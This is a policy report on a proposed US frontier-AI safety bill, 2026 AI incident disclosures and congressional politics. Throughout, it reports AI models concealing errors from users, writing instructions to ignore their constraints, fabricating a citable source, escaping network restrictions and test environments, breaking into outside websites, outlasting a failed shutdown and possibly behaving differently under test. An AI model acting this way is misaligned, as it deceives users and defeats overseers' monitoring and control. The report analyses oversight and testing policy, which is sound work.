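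Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was by then part of SpaceX, replied "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the call, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. It also notes that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a possible stock listing, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work. Martin reported that other AI executives saw no need for a slowdown.

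### Further disclosures

On 16 September OpenAI described six more cases from roughly the previous six months and promised to report such behaviour routinely, whether or not it had harmed anyone. During development, GPT-5.6 Sol had written itself hidden notes with reminders to conceal errors from users. An unreleased model had put instructions to disregard its constraints into its own notes. Another had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. None of the six had serious consequences, but OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

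On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics on 18 June. The government found no access to personal information, but Albanese complained that OpenAI had been slow to reveal the breach. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* put the delay at 84 days. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though only to reach public information. Transluce, a research lab, separately found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI also found 53 cases in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online.

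On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. The number came from unnamed sources and included failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the episodes came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm. Because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. For instance, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in an experiment where escape was the only way to finish the task. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

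On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work. The run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, and on 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. Warner took his bill to the Senate floor the next day.

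### The response in Washington

By then Trump had dismissed the warnings. Speaking to reporters in Ireland on the weekend of Amodei's essay, he said that the government could add guardrails, but that America led China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way. On 14 September he called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "hoax". In the same post he asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, was equally struck that executives were asking for oversight, but drew the opposite conclusion, that Washington was "pushing an open door".

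House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that rushing into an emergency session would lose the race with China. On 15 September he also said that companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", as NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

A company can delay its own model, as OpenAI did two weeks later. But the employees' main point was that a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and Johnson and Sacks did not answer it. Competitors cannot always agree to slow down together, because antitrust law restricts what they may coordinate. Johnson's worry about China is a version of the same problem between countries, and Amodei expected the international part of his plan to be difficult.

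A group of House Democrats called on Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. They had not settled on a bill, and their statement, quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, conceded that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate the technology. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, also demanded immediate action, although NEPM's report described Democrats as apparently ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. The House left as planned after the week of 14 September, before the news from Australia or OpenAI's second pause.

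Republicans did not all agree. Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI, and he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without harming America's lead. Still, most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and any bill would then have had to pass the House and get Trump's signature. When Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, Roll Call reported.

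### Public opinion before the midterms

Most registered voters considered AI regulation urgent before the Hugging Face incident. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that in a survey of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May, 40 per cent said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37 per cent said it was very urgent.

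The incidents and warnings seem to have moved opinion only a little. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, found that 66 per cent of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Reuters/Ipsos polled registered voters over six days ending on 5 October. About 62 per cent agreed that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. In the same poll, 57 per cent thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54 per cent thought this of Congress.

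The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. They asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 64 per cent chose "too fast", including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Some 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

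Poll answers on China depend heavily on how the question is worded. Reuters/Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September and asked whether it mattered more to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Respondents chose safety by 73 per cent to 23, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good, against 13 per cent who thought it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September with a margin of error of 2.5 points, found that most also thought America had to develop AI faster than China. Many people evidently want both a slowdown and a lead over China, and give up the lead only when a pollster makes them choose.

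Although AI regulation had wide support, the issue did not necessarily decide many votes. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the 1,502 registered voters surveyed in September thought AI was moving too fast, but that AI ranked last among 13 issues voters cared about. The survey was commissioned by a new organisation that had reason to hope for a higher ranking, since its founder, Alex Bores, was a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. A senator who blocked an AI bill in September therefore ran less political risk than the large majorities for regulation might suggest.

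### Warner's case for acting

Warner gave his own reasons in an interview with Reuters on 16 September. "I'm not a doomer," he said, calling talk of human extinction "over the top", according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*. He feared instead that groups of AI agents might "jump the fence" and take over a banking system, a water system or a hospital.

None of the summer's incidents had gone that far. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the Australian portal held statistics and did not run hospital systems. But agents had already entered systems that nobody had told them to attack, and a similar intrusion could do serious damage in a hospital even if the agents were only trying to improve their score. Because Warner's argument did not assume that AI would become hostile or superhuman, it could appeal to senators who thought Hubinger's 10 per cent was absurd.

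He wanted Congress to pass safety standards by the end of the year. He thought "a set of safety protocols" was the only thing it could get done in the short term, and he suggested Britain's as a possible model. He had larger ideas for later, including a new federal agency for AI and perhaps an antitrust exemption to let companies discuss safety with one another. He also proposed making safety standards a condition of corporate tax breaks, which he thought would be relatively easy to legislate. Like many Democrats, he wanted international cooperation that included China, and he denied that a slower pace would end innovation.

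Warner was reviewing a bipartisan bill whose supporters included Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, but he would not back it as a first step. He considered it well-intentioned but too focused on reporting incidents after they happened, saying, "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back."

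## What the bill would require of AI developers

Sen. Mark Warner's bill with Schatz and Kim includes incident reporting, but its other duties, on standards, safety plans and pre-release access, would apply before anything had gone wrong. Warner's office called the bill "sweeping legislation" on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, while Roll Call reported that Warner told the Senate it was "as pared down as possible". Both descriptions are fair, because the list of duties is short but the board's standards could make them very demanding.

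Roll Call's account leaves several important points unknown:

- how the bill defines a frontier developer, a release and a reportable incident
- what penalties a developer would face
- whether the board could block a release
- whether the bill would override state laws

The July bill settles some of these points, but it gives its board different powers, so its definitions and fines can't be used to interpret the later bill.

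### Standards that developers would have to follow

The board would issue technical standards and security controls. A technical standard might specify how a developer must test a model's hacking ability and which results would require stronger safeguards. A security control is a protective measure, such as limiting which employees can copy a model's weights or cutting a test computer off from the internet. The board would choose the actual rules after the bill became law.

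Rules of this kind could have addressed several of the summer's failures. OpenAI had left its monitoring software off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and in September its automatic shutdown failed. Developers would not need new science to monitor every hacking test and check regularly that they can stop a test.

A standard for alignment itself would be much harder to write. OpenAI has admitted that the industry has not solved the problem, so there is no known method for a board to require. The board could require companies to show that a model stayed within certain limits in tests, or forbid them to connect the model to outside systems until they had done so. Such rules would burden companies far more than rules about monitoring, and it is unclear whether the board's powers would extend to both.

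The AI Risk Board in the July bill could only give advice. This bill would make the standards enforceable, which meets the main demand in a 16 September letter from a coalition of advocacy groups to Senate leaders. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. Other backers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute.

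The drawback of letting a board decide the content of the standards is that senators would vote on the bill without knowing exactly what it would require of companies. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. The argument for delegating is that Congress updates its laws slowly. If it had written detailed rules at the start of 2026, they might well have covered jailbreaks but not hundreds of agents dividing up an attack on a message board. Congress could still limit the board without writing technical rules into law, for instance by listing the kinds of harm that the standards may address.

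The board's membership would also matter, but Roll Call does not report who would sit on it. Experts from AI companies know most about how frontier models are built and tested. But they would have a sharper conflict of interest on this board than on the advisory board in the July bill, because they would be writing binding rules for their employers and their employers' competitors.

### Access 45 days before release

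Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, more than twice the 21 days in the July bill. The July bill would send models to the NSA, an intelligence agency, while this one would send them to Commerce, a civilian department whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models. The new board could sensibly rely on the Center's staff, though it would probably still need the NSA's help with classified threats.

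The duty may cover more than the most dangerous models. According to Grube, it would apply to "any new models", and Roll Call likewise refers to new models from frontier developers, without limiting the duty to their most capable ones. If these descriptions are taken literally, a company that builds frontier models would also have to submit a small model meant for phones, and it would need to know when an update turned an existing model into a new one. A board with limited staff could not examine every minor update closely, but reporters often simplify, so the bill may be narrower than this.

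The delay caused by the duty would depend on how companies scheduled their work. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to vetted partners on 26 June and postponed GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, about three months later. A 45-day wait would take up nearly half of an interval that long if a company finished its model just before launch. But developers already run their own tests after training, and the board could work at the same time. A company that would have spent 30 days on final tests anyway would lose 15 days.

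The definition of release matters here, as it does in the July bill. If sharing a model with vetted partners counted as a release, the board would have to see it 45 days before the partners did, which would delay companies that wanted to use it to defend critical infrastructure. If it did not count, a developer could give an unexamined model to many large customers by calling them partners. A cap on the number of partners or a shorter wait for defenders could help address this.

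Access could also mean questioning a model, examining its weights or reading the company's records. The July bill requires developers to provide the weights, which allow deeper testing than questioning the model alone, but Roll Call does not report whether the later bill would. A company's records can be just as useful. METR read the messages and written reasoning of OpenAI's agents to work out why they had attacked Hugging Face, and it could hardly have learned this from the model alone.

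Another question is whether retraining a model to fix a problem found during the board's review restarts the 45-day period. Suppose that a developer gives the board access to a model on 15 January for release on 1 March, and that testers find a serious jailbreak on 10 February and the developer retrains the model that day. If the retrained version counts as a new model, the release would move to 27 March, which would give the developer a reason to prefer a small patch to a thorough repair. If the original period continues, the board would have only 19 days to examine the version that customers will use. A short second review, limited to what the developer changed, would be a reasonable compromise, although retraining can also alter behaviour that the developer did not mean to change.

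### Safety plans

The closest existing equivalents to the bill's safety plans are the safety frameworks that California, New York and Illinois require. In these frameworks, a company states which dangers it looks for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them.

A company could easily satisfy a duty merely to have such a plan. It could promise "appropriate monitoring" and then argue that leaving its monitoring software off during a hacking test had been appropriate. If it had promised to run the software in every test with safeguards removed, leaving it off would clearly break the plan. The duty's strength therefore depends on whether the board could require such specific promises and whether a company would be liable for breaking its own plan. Roll Call's brief description does not settle either question.

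Someone would also have to check whether companies follow their plans. The coalition complained in its letter that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies kept their own commitments, and it asked for mandatory independent audits. Illinois already requires an independent audit every year. Roll Call does not mention audits among the duties in the Warner–Schatz–Kim bill, but the board might be able to require them through its standards. Letting companies draft their own plans is still defensible, because their internal systems differ and their engineers know where the weak points are, but it works best when an outsider can compare the plan with what the company did.

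### Incident reports and their deadlines

The July bill left incident reporting voluntary. The later bill would require frontier developers to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. CSIS found that California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models set similar deadlines that depend on an incident's severity.

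The bill's deadlines are fairly generous. California and New York require faster reports of ordinary incidents, and so would two House bills. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would set a 72-hour deadline, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. A bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers seven days, according to the Gladewater Mirror article *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

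First accounts of an incident are often wrong, as OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack seems to have been. This is an argument for a longer deadline, but Moran's bill instead accepts an initial report and requires the developer to supplement it as more information becomes available. The government then learns of an incident early, and the developer has time to investigate.

The following example shows how the bill's deadlines would fit together. It assumes that the law is in force, that a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027, and that an incident involving the model occurs and is discovered on 20 January.

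| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Last day to give the board access to the model |
| 20 January | The incident occurs |
| 23 January | Report due if the incident poses an imminent threat to national security |
| 19 February | Report due for any other incident |
| 1 March | Planned release |

In this example the board would receive even the slower report ten days before release, but it might not if the incident happened later. If the incident happened on 31 January, the 30-day deadline would fall on 2 March, a day after release. The developer could lawfully wait until after release to report any less urgent incident, such as the model escaping a test environment, that happened from 31 January to the end of February. That period covers 29 of the 45 days in which the board was examining the model. The board could close this gap by requiring developers to report every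 incident involving a model under review before they release it.

The example also assumes that the developer discovers the incident at once. Roll Call's account does not make clear whether the deadlines would run from the incident or from its discovery. If the developer noticed the incident only on 25 January, counting from discovery would move the two deadlines to 28 January and 24 February. If they ran from the incident itself, they would not change, and the 72-hour deadline would have passed before the developer knew about the incident.

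In 2026 companies often discovered incidents late. OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July, but the company did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 14 July if counted from the start of the attack, or on 23 July if counted from the discovery. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Anthropic did not identify a January incident until early September, months after even a 30-day deadline counted from the event would have expired.

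Moran's bill counts the reporting deadline from when a company discovers an incident, which avoids punishing it for missing a deadline it could not have known about. But a company that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. Lawmakers could correct for this by counting from when a developer knew of an incident or reasonably should have known. The board could also require adequate monitoring, so that a developer that left its monitoring software off would at least have broken that rule.

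At least at first, developers would probably have to decide for themselves whether an incident was urgent. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in at Hugging Face, which did little damage, posed no imminent threat to national security. A model loose in a single hospital's network might endanger patients without posing such a threat. An agent inside a power company's control system would be a much clearer case of one. In doubtful cases, a company worried about its reputation would have a reason to choose the 30-day deadline, unless the board published examples or penalised unreasonable delay.

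### Penalties, blocked releases and state law

Calling the standards enforceable implies some consequence for breaking them, but the form and size of any penalty are unknown. The size matters because 45 days on the market can be worth more to a large company than a fine. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, puts the maximum penalty under that bill at $1 million per violation per day. Roll Call's report does not indicate whether Warner, Schatz and Kim chose a figure on that scale.

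Roll Call does not report any power to block a release, either, but enforceable standards could still have that effect. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. They do not need government approval for each new model, but they may not sell one that breaks the standards. If the board worked in much the same way, a developer could release its model on 1 March unless the model failed to meet a standard already in force.

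Suppose the board finds on 20 February that the model gives reliable help with making a biological weapon. If a standard already forbids releasing such a model without certain safeguards, the developer would break the law by releasing it without them. If the board has not yet written that standard, it has nine days to do so, and federal rule-making usually takes far longer. The government would then have to persuade the developer to wait or use another law, such as export controls. The bill would therefore be weakest in its first months, when developers might already have to give the board access but the board would have few standards to apply.

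Defenders of a system without a general approval step can argue that it leaves less room for arbitrary delay. An official who can withhold permission has little need to explain why, and Warner's complaint about the June directive was that Commerce had acted without public standards. A developer can prepare for a written standard and argue that its model complies.

The duties reported by Roll Call do not include preemption of state law, and Cruz complained on the floor that federal standards also had to deal with the patchwork of state rules. Schatz and Kim had opposed Trump's attempt to discourage state regulation, so they would be unlikely to sponsor a broad override. The coalition wanted Congress to set a minimum and leave states free to go further. If the bill does not address preemption, most state duties would probably survive, because a company can usually comply with both state and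 federal rules. A California developer that met the state's 15-day reporting deadline would also meet the federal one. It would still have to file two reports, possibly with different definitions of an incident, which is the burden companies complain about.

### Models that stay inside the company

The access duty has the same gap as the July bill's. A developer that never released a model might never have to show it to the board. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and the hacks by Anthropic's and Meta's models also happened during tests. Requiring companies to show the government their finished products would have done little about mistakes in how they ran their tests.

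Other proposals deal with this more directly. The coalition asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Rep. Trahan's office expressly lists internal use in its summary of the FRONTIER Act. The act would also require the largest developers to hire independent verification organisations, which would continuously assess a developer's safeguards and could see its unredacted records at any time. An assessor with that access could have found out in June that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet, since one of the company's teams had noticed it in late May.

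Release is a practical trigger because it happens less often than internal use and is easier for a regulator to observe. During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, and employees may try several in a week. A 45-day wait before each internal use would nearly halt research, and it would also delay safety research, which requires running the models. Congress could instead choose a point inside the company, such as the first time a model runs with internet access or works on the company's own code, but it would have to define that point clearly enough for engineers to recognise it.

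The bill's other duties might cover much of the gap. Containment depends on the laboratory as much as on the model, so a standard for isolating hacking tests could protect outsiders whether or not the developer planned a release. A safety plan could cover internal use for the same reason, and a duty to report incidents could apply to any model the developer ran. These duties fall on the developer, and Roll Call does not describe them as depending on release, as access does. Whether they would apply to internal use depends on definitions that remain unknown.

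The definition of an incident would matter most. If it required serious harm, few of the summer's cases would count. In the FRONTIER Act, three of the four independent triggers for a "critical safety incident" require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Moran's list includes attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, and theft of a model's weights. Under similar wording, OpenAI would have had to report the research model that contacted an outside chatbot in September, although the model caused no known damage.

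Incident reports still come after the event, and Warner had criticised a rival bill for relying on them too heavily. They would have been useful before the Hugging Face attack, which had precursors. A report in early June that agents were leaving one another messages and getting online would have reached the government about a month before the attack. To act on it, the board would have needed staff who understood why the behaviour was dangerous. OpenAI's own managers did not understand this when they let the tests resume.

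A longer wait before release could make internal use more important. While the board examined a model for 45 days, the developer could presumably keep using it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Amodei gave this use of AI to build AI as one of his two reasons for slowing down. A mandatory delay would make customers and outside researchers wait for the model but would not, by itself, slow the developer's work on the next one. Supporters of the bill could answer that it is meant to control the risks of particular models, and that limiting the speed of AI research would need a separate law.

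### What 45 days of testing could show

Checks before release have found problems, such as the hidden notes that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to itself and the concerns that led OpenAI to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. But company employees can see how a model was trained and watch it work for months, while government testers would have less time and perhaps much less information.

Even a large testing effort can miss jailbreaks. The testers who attacked Fable 5's safeguards before its launch found no universal jailbreak, yet a reported jailbreak led Commerce to act against the model soon afterwards. If Anthropic was right that this jailbreak was narrow, the testers had not missed anything very serious. Either way, their result could not rule out every jailbreak, but it was useful because it indicated that an attacker would need a lot of work to break all the safeguards at once.

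Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, testers will see the behaviour at least once in *n* runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In one experiment, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, testers have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing an attempt in 200 runs. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 runs, they have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it in 10,000 runs and need about 300,000 runs to reach 95 per cent. A million runs by customers would produce ten cases on average.

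Testers can improve these odds by choosing conditions that provoke misbehaviour, as Anthropic did in the Opus 5.5 experiment and OpenAI did by accident when it gave its agents exercises they could not solve. A board that gave models impossible tasks in a properly isolated network could therefore learn a good deal in 45 days about how they behave under pressure, but it would still have to estimate how often customers put them under similar pressure.

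The results also depend on the software around the model, since ChatGPT's safeguards sharply reduced the misbehaviour in OpenAI's exercises. The board would need to test the bare model to assess the danger if someone stole the weights, and the finished product to assess the danger to ordinary ChatGPT users. Doing both is more realistic in a 45-day window than in a 21-day one.

Extra testing time helps less if a model can recognise a test. OpenAI's agents thought so much about how the scorer would judge them that they attacked another company to find out. Although they misbehaved during a test rather than hiding bad behaviour from testers, a model that reasons about its evaluators in such detail might also learn to tell a safety test from ordinary work, and behave well only in the test. Forty-five days of recognisable tests would then be no more informative than five. The board could address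 this by reading records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where the model is less likely to suspect a test. It would need access to those records as well as to the model.

Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, argued that more powerful models are harder to oversee because people struggle more to understand why they act as they do, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Her institute supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, so she has a stake in the debate. Still, the summer's investigations had practical problems of this kind, because the AI agents that Anthropic and METR used to read transcripts were not fully reliable.

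METR's work is also the best evidence that a short review can be worthwhile. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and corrected the company's explanation of why the agents had attacked. The team was investigating a known incident, which is easier than searching a new model for unknown faults, but it had a small fraction of the time the bill would allow. It did, however, have access to the agents' messages and reasoning. If Congress had to choose between a longer review period and fuller access, fuller access would probably be worth more.

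A single review before release also cannot cover every later use, because customers will connect a model to new tools and other people will look for ways around its safeguards. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called for continuous testing by government and independent experts in a framework she published on 7 October. The Warner–Schatz–Kim bill would at least require incident reports after release, and its board might be able to require further tests in its standards. The 45-day review would then give later testers a record of how the model behaved before release.

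## The Senate floor request of 29 September and the objection to it

When Warner went to the Senate floor on Tuesday 29 September, the House had already left Washington and the Senate was about to follow. That morning, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations on a bipartisan bill had stalled and that senators might not manage to introduce one before the election.

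Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his bill. According to Roll Call, he told the Senate that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. He wanted to deal with safety first, because if Congress got that wrong, it might never get to jobs, liability for AI agents or national security.

Schatz asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of those offerings instead. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Kim talked about the incidents that AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks and the steps some of them had taken in response. He presented the bill as one part of a "comprehensive approach". Cruz objected, which was enough to defeat the request.

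Remarks by two Republicans that day partly support Warner's claim of agreement. Hawley argued in *The Washington Post* for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment, on national security grounds. Tillis, Warner's partner on the 2024 bill, also wanted to get the process started, but suggested beginning with rules that companies would impose on themselves, perhaps with a certification like those for quality management.

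### Why senators make requests they expect to fail

Democrats were in the minority, so they could not schedule a vote on the bill. Any senator can request unanimous consent without help from the majority leader or a committee chairman, and doing so takes only a few minutes. Even if the request fails, the sponsors make their case in public and an opponent has to object openly, usually with reasons. Grube said the three senators had tried to force a vote, and linked to a press release in which Schatz's office announced the floor action beforehand. It is very unlikely that they expected to win, since Cruz was negotiating a different bill that Warner had declined to support as a first step.

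John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had tried the same thing on 16 September with his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would have required any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give the model a "kill switch" to shut it down in an emergency. The company, not the government, would have decided when to use the switch. Kennedy knew he faced resistance from both parties, according to The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’*.

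Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements and that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, the Turkish broadcaster A News reported. Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay. He admitted his bill was imperfect but said lawmakers would otherwise never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

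Four days later, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed during a training run. Kennedy's bill would probably not have applied, because the model was not on sale. A law that only required companies to have a shutdown switch would have done little anyway, because OpenAI already had roughly the kind Kennedy wanted. The AI Safety Board in Warner's bill could have required developers to test their switches regularly.

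Senators can also use a blocked request to criticize the other party. While Democrats still controlled the Senate, Dick Durbin asked it to pass the DEFIANCE Act, a bill against nonconsensual sexual images made with AI, and a Republican objected. The next day Chuck Schumer complained in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Supporting Bipartisan AI Legislation* that "only one member" from the other side had blocked it.

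Republicans, who could schedule recorded votes, used them in much the same way. On 30 September they brought up a bill on data centres' electricity costs by Jon Husted of Ohio, who was in a difficult re-election race. It won 57 votes to 43, three short of the 60 needed, according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026). Thune, the majority leader, said before the vote that it would test whether Democrats could "take yes for an answer", while Schumer called the bill a fraud. All 100 senators voted on Husted's bill, whereas Warner's request put only one opponent on record.

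Even if no senator had objected, Warner's bill was very unlikely to become law before the election. The Associated Press expected the House to be away for all of October, and Johnson was promising no legislation. The immediate benefit to the sponsors was therefore political. Warner was on the ballot five weeks later and could now tell voters that a Republican had blocked his bill. The request may still have been sincere, because the House would have found it much harder to ignore a bill in November if the Senate had already passed it. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

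### The bill's number, committee and date of introduction

A senator normally introduces a bill while the Senate is in session by handing it to the clerks, who number it. The bill then usually goes to a committee. The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent and take up and pass a bill as soon as a senator presents it. Warner could therefore ask for passage of a bill that Roll Call described that evening as "as yet unnumbered".

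In October, PYMNTS reported that Warner, Schatz and Kim had "introduced" the bill, which it described as the latest effort in Congress, but it gave no date or bill number. "Introduced" could mean that the senators formally filed the bill around the time of the floor request and the clerks numbered it afterwards, or it could refer loosely to the bill's public launch. It is less likely that the senators introduced the bill separately in October, because the Senate was in recess, although it sometimes lets members file bills at brief sessions during a break.

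The bill was therefore public by 29 September, and the October coverage describes the same bill. Its number, committee and exact date of introduction remain unconfirmed. The request for unanimous consent also let the sponsors avoid Cruz's Commerce Committee, which was the most likely to receive the bill.

The missing number also makes it easy to confuse the bill with the July one, which the U.S. Senate lists as S.5061.

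### Cruz's objections and the sponsors' answers

Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. But he argued that Warner's bill would give too much authority to the AI Safety Board and the Commerce Department.

The sponsors only partly answered this objection. Schatz's point about the companies' incentives is a reason to give a public body binding powers, but it does not show how Congress would control that body. Warner told the Senate that he had pared the bill down, but this offers little reassurance, because a short bill can leave more for the board to decide.

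Cruz's objection is also hard to reconcile with his own negotiations. On 14 September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would give the government that power. Roll Call does not report such a power in Warner's bill. Cruz may have objected less to a strong federal power than to a board and a cabinet department exercising it without an outside check.

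That would explain why Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges". Roll Call does not report what the role would be. American courts can already review most rules and orders after agencies issue them, so he presumably wanted something more. For instance, a judge might have to approve an order against a model before it took effect, as with a search warrant. This would protect companies from a politically motivated order, but few judges could assess a claim about a model's hacking ability without expert help, and a hearing might take too long in an emergency.

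Roll Call does not report any reply from the sponsors to the point about judges. Yet Warner himself had raised a similar concern in August, when he and four colleagues asked the administration how a company could rebut a finding against its model. A right to a quick hearing before a judge would have addressed both men's concerns without removing any duties from the bill.

State laws were harder to compromise on. Cruz said federal standards also had to deal with "the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Again, Roll Call reports no answer from the sponsors on the floor, though their views were well known. Schatz and Kim had tried to stop Trump's order against state regulation. In a March 2026 statement from his office, Senator Warner criticised the administration for raising preemption again after the Senate had defeated an earlier attempt by 99 votes to 1.

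Nearly every Republican senator must have voted with that majority. But the earlier proposal did not pair preemption with federal safety standards, so the vote is weak evidence of how they would treat a bill that did. The sponsors left preemption out, which kept their bill short and avoided a fight with their own side, but they also gave up the concession Cruz was most likely to want in return for his support.

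Cruz's complaint about process was stronger. He said that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner" and that good legislation had to involve both parties. Warner was asking the Senate to create a new regulator without debate, amendments or a recorded vote. The bill had no number, and its three sponsors all came from one party. Warner answered that members of both parties wanted to act, which shows a shared sense of urgency but not support for this bill.

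Cruz could also point to the CHATBOT Act, which he had written with Schatz, as an example of a better process. The bill would give parents control over children's use of AI chatbots and require companies to make the most protective settings the default. It won unanimous support in committee, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The two could evidently agree on binding rules for AI companies when a bill went through the usual stages.

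Cruz controlled some of those stages himself, which weakens his argument. The July bill, which also required pre-release access, had gone to his committee. His own talks had not yet produced a bill that the public could read and had reportedly just stalled. Senators who thought the danger was urgent had some reason to doubt that waiting would get them a vote.

Finally, Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Roll Call reports no direct reply from the sponsors, but two weeks earlier Warner had told PBS News that America could make AI safer without losing that race (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). One reason, he wrote in his August letter, is that customers may turn to Chinese models if they cannot predict what Washington will do to American ones.

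In the remarks that Roll Call reports, Cruz did not say how far the bill would set American companies back. Concern about foreign rivals does not settle the matter, because a country that releases an unsafe model first may be the first to suffer from it, and Hawley used national security to argue for mandatory testing.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

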